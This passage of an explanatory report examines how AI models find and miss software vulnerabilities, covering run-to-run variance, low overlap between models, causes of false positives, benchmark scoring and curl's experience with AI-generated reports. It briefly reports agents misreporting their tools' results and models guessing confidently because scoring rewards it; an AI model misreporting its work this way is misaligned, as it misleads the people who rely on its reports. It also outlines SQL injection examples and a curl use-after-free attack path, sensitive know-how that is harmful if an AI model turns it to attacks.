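(κ(1 − *p*) + *i*) / (κ + *i*) for *i* = 0, 1, …, 9.

For *p* = 50%, this comes to about 1.8%, whereas ten tosses of a fair coin would all come up tails only 0.1% of the time. So even on CVEs chosen for their instability, long runs of misses are much more common than you would expect from the average detection rate.

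### Different models, different lists

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a comparison that the company Echo ran in November 2026. Echo tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on three widely used open-source libraries. The models produced 446 raw findings. After Echo removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that no attacker could reach, 121 distinct findings remained. Of these, 100 came from only one model each, 20 from two models and one from all three.

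Echo sells a service that uses several models at once to find vulnerabilities, so it benefits from this result. The press release, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), also reports that all three models agreed on eight of the raw findings and that Echo's filter rejected seven of those eight.

In an interview for *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), Echo researcher Yuval Saggie described two flaws on which the models' results differed. In one of the libraries, 512 bytes of bad input can crash a service that adds files to an archive. Only Mythos reported this flaw. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was checking for a different kind of attack. GLM-5.3 rated the other flaw critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented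 behavior. Echo's validation rated its severity low.

Each model ran only once per library, and a second run of Mythos might also have differed a lot from the first. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model and how much from nondeterminism.

Contrast Security ran its scanners repeatedly, but its comparison has other problems. Three scanners reported 59 distinct findings in the 50,000 lines of Java, of which 42 came from only one scanner and 3 came from all three. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, August 2026) takes the figure in its title from those 3 shared findings. All three scanners ran on Claude models, two on Sonnet 4.6 and one on Opus 4.7, so the 5% mostly reflects differences in how the scans were organised.

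The lists also differed greatly in length, with 36, 8 and 19 findings. Even with the greatest possible overlap, all three scanners would have agreed on only 8 of 36 findings, or 22%. The published numbers are also inconsistent. If 42 findings were each reported by only one scanner, 14 by two and 3 by all three, the lists should contain 79 entries in total. They contain only 63, so the 5% is best treated as a rough figure.

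In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, 38 of the 265 confirmed vulnerabilities (14%) were found by exactly one model, compared with 83% in Echo's. Much of that gap must come from the number of scans. Echo ran each model once, so a flaw had three chances to be found. In the larger study, it had 48, and when one model missed a flaw, another usually found it. The share of findings that only one model reports is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of models and runs. Even the best configuration in the larger study, GLM-5.3, found only 160 of the 265 vulnerabilities in its two runs.

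Some differences between models persist across runs. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that Claude Opus 4.6 found in all three of its runs and GPT-5.4 found in none of its three. If both models were equally likely to find the flaw in any given run, the chance of such a complete split would be at most 1 in 32. Both models found two other flaws, one in FreeBSD and one in the cryptography library Botan, in every run.

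### What low overlap can mean

Low overlap looks like evidence that the models are making things up, and sometimes it is. But models that never make a mistake will also disagree if each of them finds only a small part of what is there. Suppose three models report nothing but real vulnerabilities, and each independently finds a share *r* of them. The share of all reported vulnerabilities that appears on all three lists is then

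*r*³ / (1 − (1 − *r*)³).

| Each model finds | On one list only | On two lists | On all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of vulnerabilities | 10% | 39% | 52% |
| 50% | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 30% | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| 15% | 84% | 15% | 0.9% |

Echo's result was 83%, 17% and 0.8%, very close to the bottom row. Three models that each found about 15% of the vulnerabilities and reported no false ones could have produced it.

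Three very bad models could also produce this overlap, if the single shared finding were the only real vulnerability and the other 120 were mistakes. Two of the models would have to make the same mistake 20 times, but models do share mistakes, as the dummy database function in Snyk's test shows. Overlap alone can't show which explanation is right, so somebody has to check the findings.

Echo tried to exploit the 55 findings, out of 121, that the models had rated high or critical, using test programs that GLM-5.3 had written. According to Saggie, 13 did not work, 11 worked but did less damage than the model had claimed, and 31 deserved their rating. Since all three models agreed on only one finding, at least 30 of those 31 serious flaws were missing from at least one model's list. Errors and incomplete search both contributed to the disagreement, but incomplete search seems to have been the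 bigger problem among the findings rated as severe.

Other figures from 2026, measured on different code, also point to incomplete search. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos had 80% precision on insecure direct object references but only 13.9% recall. Claude Opus 5 had the best recall of any model running without Semgrep's own additions, at 38.2%. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* gives a recall of 13% to 17% for GLM-5.3 and versions of Grok 4.6, with precision at roughly 70% to 90% for most models. Models with recall that low would rarely report the same vulnerabilities, even if all their findings were correct.

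Claude Code's precision was 14% in Semgrep's 2025 test, so most of the findings that differed between two scans were probably false. That can still happen with a simple set-up. Contrast Security's engineers reviewed all the high and critical findings from their three scanners and found many false positives, including warnings about dead code. The basic scanner had the longest list of findings but missed the two clearest real vulnerabilities, a way around an authorisation check and an insecure direct object reference. The other two scanners found both.

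## How do models come to report vulnerabilities that are not there?

Most false findings start with code that resembles a vulnerability. For example, the code may put a visitor's text into something that looks like a database query, or a function may allocate memory and return without releasing it. The model reports a flaw without finding what makes the code harmless. Other false reports describe functions or logs that do not exist. Such reports were a serious burden on open-source projects in 2024 and 2025, but at least one heavily targeted project had almost stopped receiving them by October 2026.

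### A query that no database runs

The dummy function in Snyk's benchmark, which all 25 runs reported as SQL injection, is short enough to go through line by line. The comments are additions:

```javascript
function dbQuery(sql) {                  // 1: the name suggests a database
  console.log("Query:", sql);            // 2: prints the text to a log
  return [];                             // 3: always an empty list
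}

app.get("/users", (req, res) => {        // 4: runs when someone opens /users
  const username = req.query.username;   // 5: source: the visitor's text
  const sql = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '"
            + username + "'";            // 6: pastes it into a query
  const results = dbQuery(sql);          // 7: looks like a sink
  res.json(results);                     // 8: sends back the empty list
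});
```

Lines 5 and 6 repeat the mistake from the lamp shop, and line 7 passes the resulting query to a function whose name suggests a database call. But line 2 only prints the text and line 3 returns an empty list, so the visitor gets `[]` whatever she types. The worst she can do is put misleading lines into the log, which is a different and usually minor weakness.

`dbQuery` is in the same short file, so missing context cannot explain this error. The models seem to have relied on the shape of the code. The surrounding code may have contributed, because three other handlers in the file do insert a visitor's text unsafely into a web page, a file path and a shell command. Every run correctly reported all three.

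Another application in the benchmark, a to-do list, contains this line:

```javascript
deleteTodo: (id) => db.prepare("DELETE FROM todos WHERE id = " + id).all(),
```

Here `db` is a real database. Programmers often use `prepare` for parameterised queries, but this line pastes `id` into the text before `prepare` receives it, which removes the protection that parameters give. If `id` arrives as raw text from a web request, a visitor who sends `1 OR 1=1` deletes every task in the table. The attack would fail if the calling code turned `id` into a number first. Every run reported this injection, probably correctly, but Snyk's own analyser missed it.

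The two pieces of code look alike and got the same verdict. In the Sonnet 4.6 runs, they were the only code reported for SQL injection outside Snyk's reference set. If Snyk is right about both, half of those extra reports were correct.

### Overlooking what makes the code safe

A variable's name alone can mislead a model. Li and colleagues describe a model's analysis of a Linux sound driver in which a variable called `new` holds a single byte. In C++, `new` is a keyword that allocates memory, but the driver is written in C, where it is an ordinary name. The model treated the variable as a pointer to newly allocated memory, reported that it might be null, and never corrected the mistake in the rest of its analysis.

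*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same weakness three years earlier. The researchers tested eight models with a framework named SecLLMHolmes, which contains 228 pieces of code: 48 handwritten, 30 from real projects before and after a fix, and 150 variants with changes that should not confuse an expert. Renaming a variable to `buffer` led to reports of buffer overflows that did not exist. When the researchers added a safe call to `strcat`, a C function that often causes overflows, GPT-4 flagged the call as vulnerable. Changing names or adding library functions produced wrong answers in up to 26% of cases for Google's PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. The models and percentages are long obsolete, but the mistake over `new` is of the same type.

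Models also overlook the protection itself. In one of the hand-written programs, a function builds a query with placeholders and returns the query and the values to a second function, which passes them separately to the database library, the defence that MITRE favours. GPT-4 nevertheless hallucinated that the first function put the username and password into the query without sanitizing them. None of the other models followed the data correctly either.

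Models that misread control flow report vulnerabilities on paths that no running program can take. The text editor Vim has two functions named `gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar`, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, and any build contains only one of them. In another case from Li and colleagues, a model matched the first of two consecutive calls to this function to the Haiku version and the second to the Windows version.

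Sometimes the code that rules out a vulnerability is in a different function. Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel after correctly noticing that `create_cache` can fail and return without releasing memory it has already allocated. The finding was false because the calling function, `zs_create_pool`, handles this failure by jumping to error-handling code that destroys the whole pool and releases the memory.

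### Input that no attacker controls

A sink is dangerous only if an attacker can influence what reaches it. A model given a query from an administrator's maintenance script, without information about who can run the script, will falsely report a vulnerability.

Snyk's to-do application contains a subtler example, in which the rule-based analyser may have made the mistake. The application deletes a user's old attachment by looking up its stored file name in the database. Snyk's analyser reports path traversal in this code, because a stored name beginning with `../` could point to a file outside the uploads folder. Opus 4.6 at high effort never reported it, and Snyk counted that as a miss.

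However, the stored name comes from a field called `filename`, while the visitor's own name for the file goes into `originalname`. Multer, a common upload library that uses these fields, generates a random `filename` by default. If the application keeps that default, a visitor cannot put `../` into the stored name, and the model was right not to report a vulnerability. Snyk acknowledges that its reference set may overstate some issues.

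### Invented details and leading questions

A fabricated report on the lamp shop might describe a function called `parse_item()` that copies the item's name into a fixed-size buffer, and include a made-up crash log as proof. Anyone who searches the shop's code for that name will find within seconds that the function doesn't exist.

An agent can also misreport its tools' results, for instance by writing that a scanner confirmed a flaw when it did not. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) list this as a known problem in their survey of such failures, *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, but note that no security studies have focused on it.

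A prompt such as "Find the vulnerability in this file" implies that there is one. Ding and colleagues cite SecLLMHolmes as evidence that models invent flaws to satisfy the prompt, but its results are mixed. In one of its tests, Ullah and colleagues gave models a program that could write past the end of a buffer and a patched version of it, running each prompt ten times at temperature zero. When asked whether the code contained this weakness, a PaLM 2 model answered yes every time for both versions. When the researchers dropped the question and only told the model that it was a security expert analysing code for this weakness, it answered no every time for both. Its answer therefore depended on the wording of the prompt and not on the code. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered no to the direct question every time for both versions, so the question did not lead every model to report a flaw.

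When asked for a broad security audit, models also give general advice, which then counts as false findings. In Snyk's benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 at high effort averaged 0.46 reports per run about missing resource limits and 0.22 about cross-site request forgery (where another website triggers actions in a logged-in user's name) that were not in the reference set. Opus 4.6 added no reports of either kind with the same prompt. Snyk describes some of the extra reports as review comments outside the scope of the test.

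### How common each cause is

The first version of the study by Li and colleagues, from January 2026, compared five research tools built on language models with CodeQL and Semgrep on 24 projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel, Vim, Jenkins and Keycloak. Two authors spent more than 150 hours examining 385 warnings by hand and found 363 of them false. The most common cause, at 37%, was analysis that did not follow the data far enough from function to function. Mistaking harmless code for a source or sink accounted for 19%.

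A later revision added Codex, Claude Code and two more rule-based analysers, and classified 5,896 false positives. Grouped by type of tool, its counts give these shares:

| Main cause | Specialised LLM tools (3,896) | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 (103) | Rule-based analysers (1,888) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless code mistaken for a source, sink or similar | 76% | 42% | 38% |
| Relevant code elsewhere not taken into account | 8% | 19% | 28% |
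| Impossible path through the program | 4% | 15% | 11% |
| Overlooked check, sanitizer or clean-up | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Other | 3% | 6% | 13% |

Codex is missing from the table because it had only nine false positives.

Across all tools, mistaken sources and sinks now made up 63% of the errors and missing context only 15%, the reverse of January's order. The counting method probably explains much of that reversal. In January, the researchers took at most ten warnings per tool and project, so a tool with many warnings counted for little more than one with few. In the revision, IRIS with GPT-4 produced 1,870 of the false positives, and 88% of those were attributed to mistaken sources and sinks. For example, it labelled `Map.put()`, which only stores a value in memory, as a sink. The revision also assigned each finding to the first category that applied, starting with mistaken sources and sinks,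 so a finding with several errors went there if any of them involved a source or sink. Codex also classified the causes, and 88% of the 425 classifications that the researchers checked were correct.

The figures are more useful for comparing one tool before and after a change of model. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4 in IRIS, false positives fell from at least 1,870 to 211. The newer model was much better at labelling sources and sinks, so the share of false positives caused by mislabelled ones fell from 88% to 55%, while the share caused by overlooked checks rose from 4% to 21%.

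### The same function before and after a patch

If models judge by resemblance, they should have particular trouble telling a vulnerable function from its patched version, since a patch may change only one condition. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* They combined about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions with their patched versions in one dataset and with unrelated harmless functions in another. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five open models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset, either to give only a verdict or to reason first.

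Trained and tested with unrelated functions, the model Qwen3-8B looked quite good. It flagged 84% of the vulnerable functions and 23% of the harmless ones. On patched versions it did far worse:

| Fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 25% |
| With unrelated functions, verdict only | 97% | 94% |
| With unrelated functions, reasoning first | 63% | 60% |
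| With patched versions, verdict only | 72% | 62% |
| With patched versions, reasoning first | 49% | 43% |

Fine-tuning greatly changed how often the models flagged code but barely improved their ability to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. Even after training on patched versions, the five models were 52% to 58% accurate. A program that called every function vulnerable would score about 56%, because the dataset contains more vulnerable functions than patched ones.

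Huang and colleagues call this failure the Semantic Trap. They argue that the models learn what vulnerable code tends to look like but miss the logic that makes it vulnerable. Two other tests support this. The models did worse after changes that don't affect a program's behaviour, such as new names or extra comments. For models trained to give only a verdict, performance also correlated very weakly (below 0.1) with how much text the patch had changed. The models trained to reason had fewer of these symptoms, but they found fewer vulnerabilities, often misread control flow and made up the behaviour of library functions.

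The 94% may overstate the rate for code the model has not seen. Both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions, yet the model flagged 84% of them in one test set and 97% in the other. If the researchers split the two datasets into training and test sets separately, the second test set would have included functions the model had already seen labelled as vulnerable, and the model would flag their near-identical patched versions too. Wrong labels are another problem, because Huang and colleagues say only that the label accuracy of their three source collections exceeds 50%, and no model can score well against labels that are often wrong. The study also did not test frontier models, which may be better at telling vulnerable functions from patched ones.

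### Scoring that rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state guesses as facts, instead of saying they are unsure, in large part because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Developers who train and select models for such scores will get models that guess confidently.

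Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and make errors costly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering brings on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, so a model that is 50% sure loses 1 point on average by answering.

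Vulnerability benchmarks vary in how strongly they encourage guessing. One that counts only how many known vulnerabilities a model rediscovers has no penalty for false findings at all. The F1 score does have one, but it is mild. Another way to write F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (number of findings + number of real vulnerabilities).

An extra finding with probability *p* of being correct adds 2*p* on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. A tool with an F1 of 40% can therefore raise its score by reporting any finding with more than a 20% chance of being real, even though four out of five findings near that threshold would be false.

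The argument fits cases in which the model lacks information, such as when it is given a single function without its callers. It explains the `dbQuery` reports less well, because the answer was in the file.

### Fabricated reports and the end of curl's bounty

Bug bounties give people a similar incentive, because they pay outsiders for valid vulnerability reports and rarely penalize wrong ones much. Language models reduced the effort of sending a wrong report, because anyone could now produce a long, professional-looking one without understanding the code.

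The best-known case is curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. According to Ding and colleagues, its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was describing the disruption from AI-generated reports in early 2024. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports submitted to curl's bug bounty were low-quality AI output, and only about 5% were valid. The remaining 75% or so failed for other reasons. Some of these may have involved AI help that nobody spotted, but people were clearly capable of sending bad reports without it.

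Rejecting a fabricated report takes much longer than generating one, because a maintainer has to look up the functions it names and follow the path it describes. Ding and colleagues point out that people used to treat clear writing as a sign of careful analysis when deciding what to read first, and that language models have made this sign much less useful. In January 2026, Stenberg announced that the bounty would end, in order to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports.

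By October the situation had changed. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports have practically disappeared since the spring. In the preceding few months, curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports, all prepared with some use of AI. Stenberg describes them as typically accurate but much too long.

The reports most likely improved because the models did. The end of the bounty may also have driven away the most careless senders, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because people kept sending AI-assisted reports in large numbers. Stenberg adds that AI, like human reporters, is still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, so an accurate report may describe a bug that is not a vulnerability.

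### Is token prediction the root cause?

Ding and colleagues use the term "AI slop" for security reports and patches that read well but are technically wrong. They sort it into three groups: invented vulnerabilities, patches that look right but don't fix the flaw, and old or trivial findings repackaged as new ones. Repackaged findings can be hard to recognise because projects sometimes fix a vulnerability without announcing it, which leaves no public record that the finding is old.

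The survey attributes all three groups to one cause. Human experts work out how a program behaves and check each step, whereas a language model predicts likely text, and when it lacks a fact it continues with something plausible. The survey accepts that step-by-step reasoning and tools narrow this gap, but does not accept that they close it. It expects slop to become more fluent and harder to recognise until systems verify what models generate.

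Predicting the next token does not in itself check a claim against the program, but this cannot explain why fabrication was once common and is now rare, because the models of 2023 and those behind curl's recent reports all produce text this way. The survey's main evidence for invented vulnerabilities comes from studies published between 2022 and 2025, before most of that improvement. Its proposed remedy has held up better than its diagnosis, since Stenberg notes that AI-assisted reports now often come with good programs that reproduce the problem.

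The same model can also produce far more false positives in one tool than in another. On the C and C++ projects in the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 produced 2 false positives in Codex and at least 395 in RepoAudit, which has the model trace paths from predefined starting points. On Java, 32% of the findings from Codex were false, compared with 79% for IRIS running the same model. Labelling errors by Codex are unlikely to explain differences this large. Codex also made about 32 tool calls per finding, compared with 21 for Claude Code, so it may have checked more before reporting.

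Rule-based analysers don't predict tokens, yet they produced 1,888 of the false positives in the study. They too mistook harmless code for sources and sinks, followed impossible paths and overlooked checks. CodeQL's most common error, at 36%, was failing to consider relevant code elsewhere in the project.

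## How do models come to miss vulnerabilities that are there?

Unlike a false positive, a missed vulnerability doesn't appear in the report for an engineer to check, so it usually goes unnoticed until somebody else finds it. One vulnerability that the curl project fixed in December 2024 had been in the code for almost 25 years. Models miss vulnerabilities for several reasons, and rerunning the scan helps with only some of them.

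### Code that the model never reads

An agent can miss a vulnerability because it never opens the file that contains it. In Echo's comparison, GLM-5.3 never opened the part of an archive library where Mythos found a crash. Agents take a different path through the code on each run, so another run may well reach the file.

That works less well for code that looks unimportant every time. Stenberg (2026), in *[SECURITY ADVISORIES] curl 8.22.0*, lists ten vulnerabilities, including one involving wolfSSL, one of several encryption libraries that curl can use, and one in wcurl, a small companion script. An agent that concentrates on the main program and its usual settings could skip both on every run.

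The search can also end too early, because developers cap the number of steps or the cost. curl has about 185,000 lines of C, or about 1.9 million tokens at roughly ten tokens a line, so an agent limited to 500,000 tokens can read about a quarter of it. If the agent always starts with the files that look most dangerous, a second run will mostly reread them. Pointing the second run at a different part of the code is better.

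Higher effort doesn't help much when the model can already read all the code. Snyk ran Opus 4.6 on its tiny applications at medium and high effort. High effort used about 30% more tokens and took twice as long, but recall rose only from 68.0% to 68.2%. For Sonnet 4.6, recall rose from 80.9% to 81.3%.

### A flaw spread over several functions

A model can also read all the right code and fail to see how the pieces fit together. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, describes a flaw of this kind, one of the worst in curl for a long time. Programs that use curl's library create an "easy handle" for each transfer and a "multi handle" that manages any number of transfers at once. An attack goes like this:

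1. A program starts uploading data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a protocol that runs several transfers over one connection.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a response and resets the transfer, but leaves the connection open.
3. curl shuts down the transfer, but by mistake keeps a pointer to its easy handle.
4. The program frees the easy handle, as it should, and then closes the multi handle.
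5. While closing the multi handle, curl allocates memory for incoming data, and this can be the same memory that the easy handle used to occupy. curl then follows the old pointer and may run code that the server has just sent.

Steps 4 and 5 look harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the pointer left over from step 3. The server also has to behave in a way that no normal server would. (The attack needs so many other conditions that Stenberg expects most attempts to end in a crash.)

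A model that labels one function at a time can find such a flaw only by guessing, however often it runs. An agent can find it by following the handle through all five steps, and each further run gives it another chance to do that. Luna Tong at Anthropic found this flaw with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities.

### One example reported, the rest left out

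Suppose the lamp shop's code pastes user text into queries in six places. A model may report only one of them, and a developer who fixes only that line leaves the other five vulnerable.

Snyk blames this habit for the misses in its larger test application, the to-do list. The delete call that Snyk's analyser flags as path traversal appears in two branches of the code, one for replacing an attachment and one for removing it. Opus 4.6 at high effort, the best configuration on this application, missed every path traversal in the reference set in all five runs. It also missed two of the three findings about resource limits (places where a visitor can make the server do too much work).

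Only the resource limits really fit Snyk's explanation that the model stops after the first instance, because it reported one and left out two. It can't have stopped after the first path traversal, since it never reported any, and even one report would have counted under Snyk's loose matching.

The other models probably missed the same findings. Every configuration found between 50% and 53% of the path traversals in the whole benchmark, and all of them found the one in a simpler application on every run. The models may all be overlooking real vulnerabilities, or they may be right not to report them, if the upload library's random file names rule out the attack. Whether the error is the models' or Snyk's, it is stable, and four more runs added nothing to the first.

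Giving the model a flaw it has reported and asking for every other place with the same pattern is more promising than repeating the original question. According to Stenberg, many outside researchers already do this with curl. Whenever the project announces new CVEs, they feed them and their fixes to models to look for similar mistakes. A rule-based analyser also does this well because it applies the same rule to every line.

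### Reassuring names and comments

Names and comments can make unsafe code look safe. The lamp shop might pass the visitor's text through this function before building the query:

```python
# Removes anything that could be dangerous in SQL
def sanitize(text):
    return text.strip()
```

`strip()` only removes spaces and line breaks from the ends of the text, so `lamp' OR 'a'='a` comes out unchanged. A model will classify the query as safe if it relies on the comment, or if it processes only the call `sanitize(name)` without looking up the function. Ullah and colleagues provoked the opposite error, false reports of overflows, with the name `buffer`.

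A misleading comment is the same on every run, so it pushes the model toward the same wrong answer each time. Another run will help if the model was almost equally likely to give either answer, but an engineer would do better to delete the comments and give the functions neutral names first. Reassuring names don't always mislead models, and `prepare` in Snyk's to-do application misled none of them.

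### A correct finding thrown away

Many systems filter the model's first findings before a person sees them. This removes false positives, but it can also remove real vulnerabilities. If the model finds 80% of the vulnerabilities and the filter keeps 85% of those, only 68% of the vulnerabilities reach the report.

GitHub's alert review discards reports with missing or inconsistent details, so it could reject a correct finding that has a wrong line number. The same finding might pass on the next run if the model gets the number right. A fixed rule, such as ignoring everything that only administrators can trigger, will discard the same findings every time. Somebody has to read a sample of the rejected findings to notice this.

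Maintainers also change what they accept as a vulnerability. In autumn 2026, curl's maintainers were gradually raising the requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, and now class more far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. Ignoring such a case would have been a false negative in spring but not in November.

### Most of the misses in Snyk's test were stable

Snyk's figures make it possible to estimate how many misses another run could have repaired. The reference set has 44 findings. Assuming that Snyk counted each of them once per configuration, they divide up like this:

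| Configuration | Found in all five runs | Found in some runs | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium effort | 25 | 0 | 19 |
| Opus 4.6, high effort | 25 | 1 | 18 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 26 | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 29 | 7 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 29 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 134 | 24 | 62 |

(For Opus 4.6 at medium effort, 25 of 44 is 57%, below the 68% recall that Snyk reports. Snyk probably averaged over projects.)

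In 86 cases, a configuration missed a finding at least once, and in 62 of those (72%), it missed the finding in all five runs. Repeated runs added no findings for Opus 4.6 at medium effort, which found the same 25 every time.

A different model would sometimes have found the missed vulnerability. Opus 4.6 never found the missing protection against cross-site request forgery, while Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 found it every time. But only Sonnet 4.6 at high effort ever reported the reference findings on improper sanitization, with a recall of 20%.

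On a large codebase, where much of the variation comes from which files the agent opens, random misses probably make up a larger share.

### What an empty report is worth

An empty report is reassuring only if the scan would probably have found a flaw that was there. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a shop has a particular SQL injection, and a scan finds that flaw 60% of the time when it is present. Out of 200 such shops, 100 have the flaw, and the scan finds it in 60 and misses it in 40. If there are no false alarms, the 100 shops without the flaw also get empty reports. So 40 of the 140 shops with empty reports, or about 29%, have the flaw.

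In general, with a prior probability *p* and a chance *r* of finding the flaw, the probability after an empty report is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

For a prior of 50%, this gives:

| Chance that the scan finds the flaw | Probability of the flaw after an empty report |
|---|---|
| 14% | 46% |
| 38% | 38% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

The top two rows correspond to the recall that Semgrep measured for Mythos and Claude Opus 5 on insecure direct object references. At 14% recall, an empty report is almost no evidence that the code is free of these vulnerabilities. A second empty report lowers the probability of a vulnerability further only if the second scan can catch what the first one missed.

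Average recall can also mislead on code that the same tool has scanned before. Suppose a project has 100 vulnerabilities, and a tool always finds the same 60 and never finds the other 40, so its recall is 60%. After the developers fix those 60, they scan again and get an empty report, although 40 vulnerabilities remain. The tool's recall on those 40 is zero, so the developers will learn nothing about them by repeating the scan.

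### Why nobody knows the recall on real code

To measure recall, researchers need a complete list of the vulnerabilities in the code, and no such list exists for real software of substantial size. Benchmarks use substitutes, each with its own bias.

Published CVEs are one substitute for a complete list of vulnerabilities, but they include only flaws that somebody found, and a model's training data may have described them. Snyk's list omits whatever its own analyser misses. Galea Curmi and Wilde pooled the confirmed findings of all their scans. Their best configuration found 60% of that pool, but the pool excludes any vulnerability that every scan missed. If such vulnerabilities exist, the true recall is below 60%.

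Recall can depend more on the code tested and the list of known vulnerabilities than on the model. Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 81% in Snyk's test, while Mythos, a much stronger model, had 13.9% in Semgrep's. Snyk's applications are tiny and contain many textbook flaws, whereas Semgrep's test involved insecure direct object references, which are often missing access checks. A model can recognise that a check is missing only if it has information about who should have access to what.

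In the main task of CyberGym, a well-known benchmark built on past vulnerabilities in open-source software, the model gets a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model would have found the flaws without the descriptions.

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, can in principle also estimate how many vulnerabilities there are. If one scan finds *n*₁ vulnerabilities, an independent scan finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same, the total is roughly *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. With 40 and 30 findings and 12 in common, the estimate is 100. But scans are rarely independent, because a flaw that is hard for one to find is usually hard for the other, so the method tends to underestimate the total and overestimate recall. For example, two runs of Opus 4.6 at medium effort each found the same 25 of Snyk's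 44 findings, which gives an estimated total of 25.

Experienced maintainers can't tell how many flaws are left either. In late May 2026, the curl project estimated that it might reach 55 CVEs by the end of the year. According to Stenberg's email *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*, the project had already published 45 and had at least 20 more on the way. By November, it had confirmed 81.

### curl in August 2026

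AI tools had already searched curl unusually thoroughly by then. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a May post on Stenberg's blog, reports that these tools, mainly AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings had become CVEs.

The curl project had refused vulnerability reports for a month to give its maintainers a rest, and they feared receiving too many when it reopened in early August. Stenberg (2026) counted only seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability. On August 24, Stenberg posted that three CVEs were pending for the next release, that Mythos "says it can’t find any more" and that Codex Security "shows an empty list". AISLE then ran its system on curl, and the next day Stenberg posted the score as "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29".

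curl 8.22.0 came out on September 2 with ten CVEs, six of them from AISLE's reports and all six of low severity. Stenberg did not treat that as the final count. Stenberg's email *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* explains that the team had paused its assessments a few days before the release. It already knew that some of the reports still in the queue were real vulnerabilities, and most of the queue came from AISLE.

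AISLE used the result in its marketing. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes Stenberg's posts from August, sums up the outcome as "six to zero", and ends by offering readers a paid audit of their own code. The company says on its customer page that the maintainers rejected only one of the 29 reports as a false positive and accepted the others that got no CVE as minor bugs.

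The maintainers, not AISLE, decided what was a vulnerability, and Stenberg had announced the empty results before AISLE began. The case is therefore good evidence that curl had vulnerabilities even though two of the best-known systems reported none, but much weaker evidence that AISLE's system is better.

Each system had scanned curl before, which complicates the comparison. The maintainers had already fixed what Mythos and Codex Security reported earlier, so the zeros reflect only what those two could find among the flaws that remained. Unless the six flaws were introduced after AISLE's earlier scans, those scans missed them too. AISLE says it made important improvements to its product in late summer, which may be why it found them this time.

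Nobody has published how many runs each system made, what instructions it was given or how much money was spent on it. The systems may also have had different thresholds for reporting. A system that drops everything that looks like a minor bug can return an empty list where one that reports such bugs returns dozens of findings. AISLE's result also came partly from people. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) praises the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings.

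Three weeks later, on September 15, Anthropic reported the HTTP/2 flaw described above, which the maintainers rated high, above all six of AISLE's. Stenberg doesn't say when the mistake entered the code. But curl had stopped taking new features for version 8.22.0 in early August, so the flaw was probably there on August 24, when Mythos found nothing more and AISLE's search apparently missed it too.

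curl then joined Anthropic's scanning programme, and on November 5 it received 45 more reports of supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what became of them. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more were not even bugs, and one was completely wrong: its suggested fix would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about. Some of the five may be newer than August. As far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic has not said which model the scanner uses or how often it repeats a scan, so outsiders can't tell whether a better model or simply another attempt turned up what the August search had missed.

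## Can a correct verdict rest on a false explanation?

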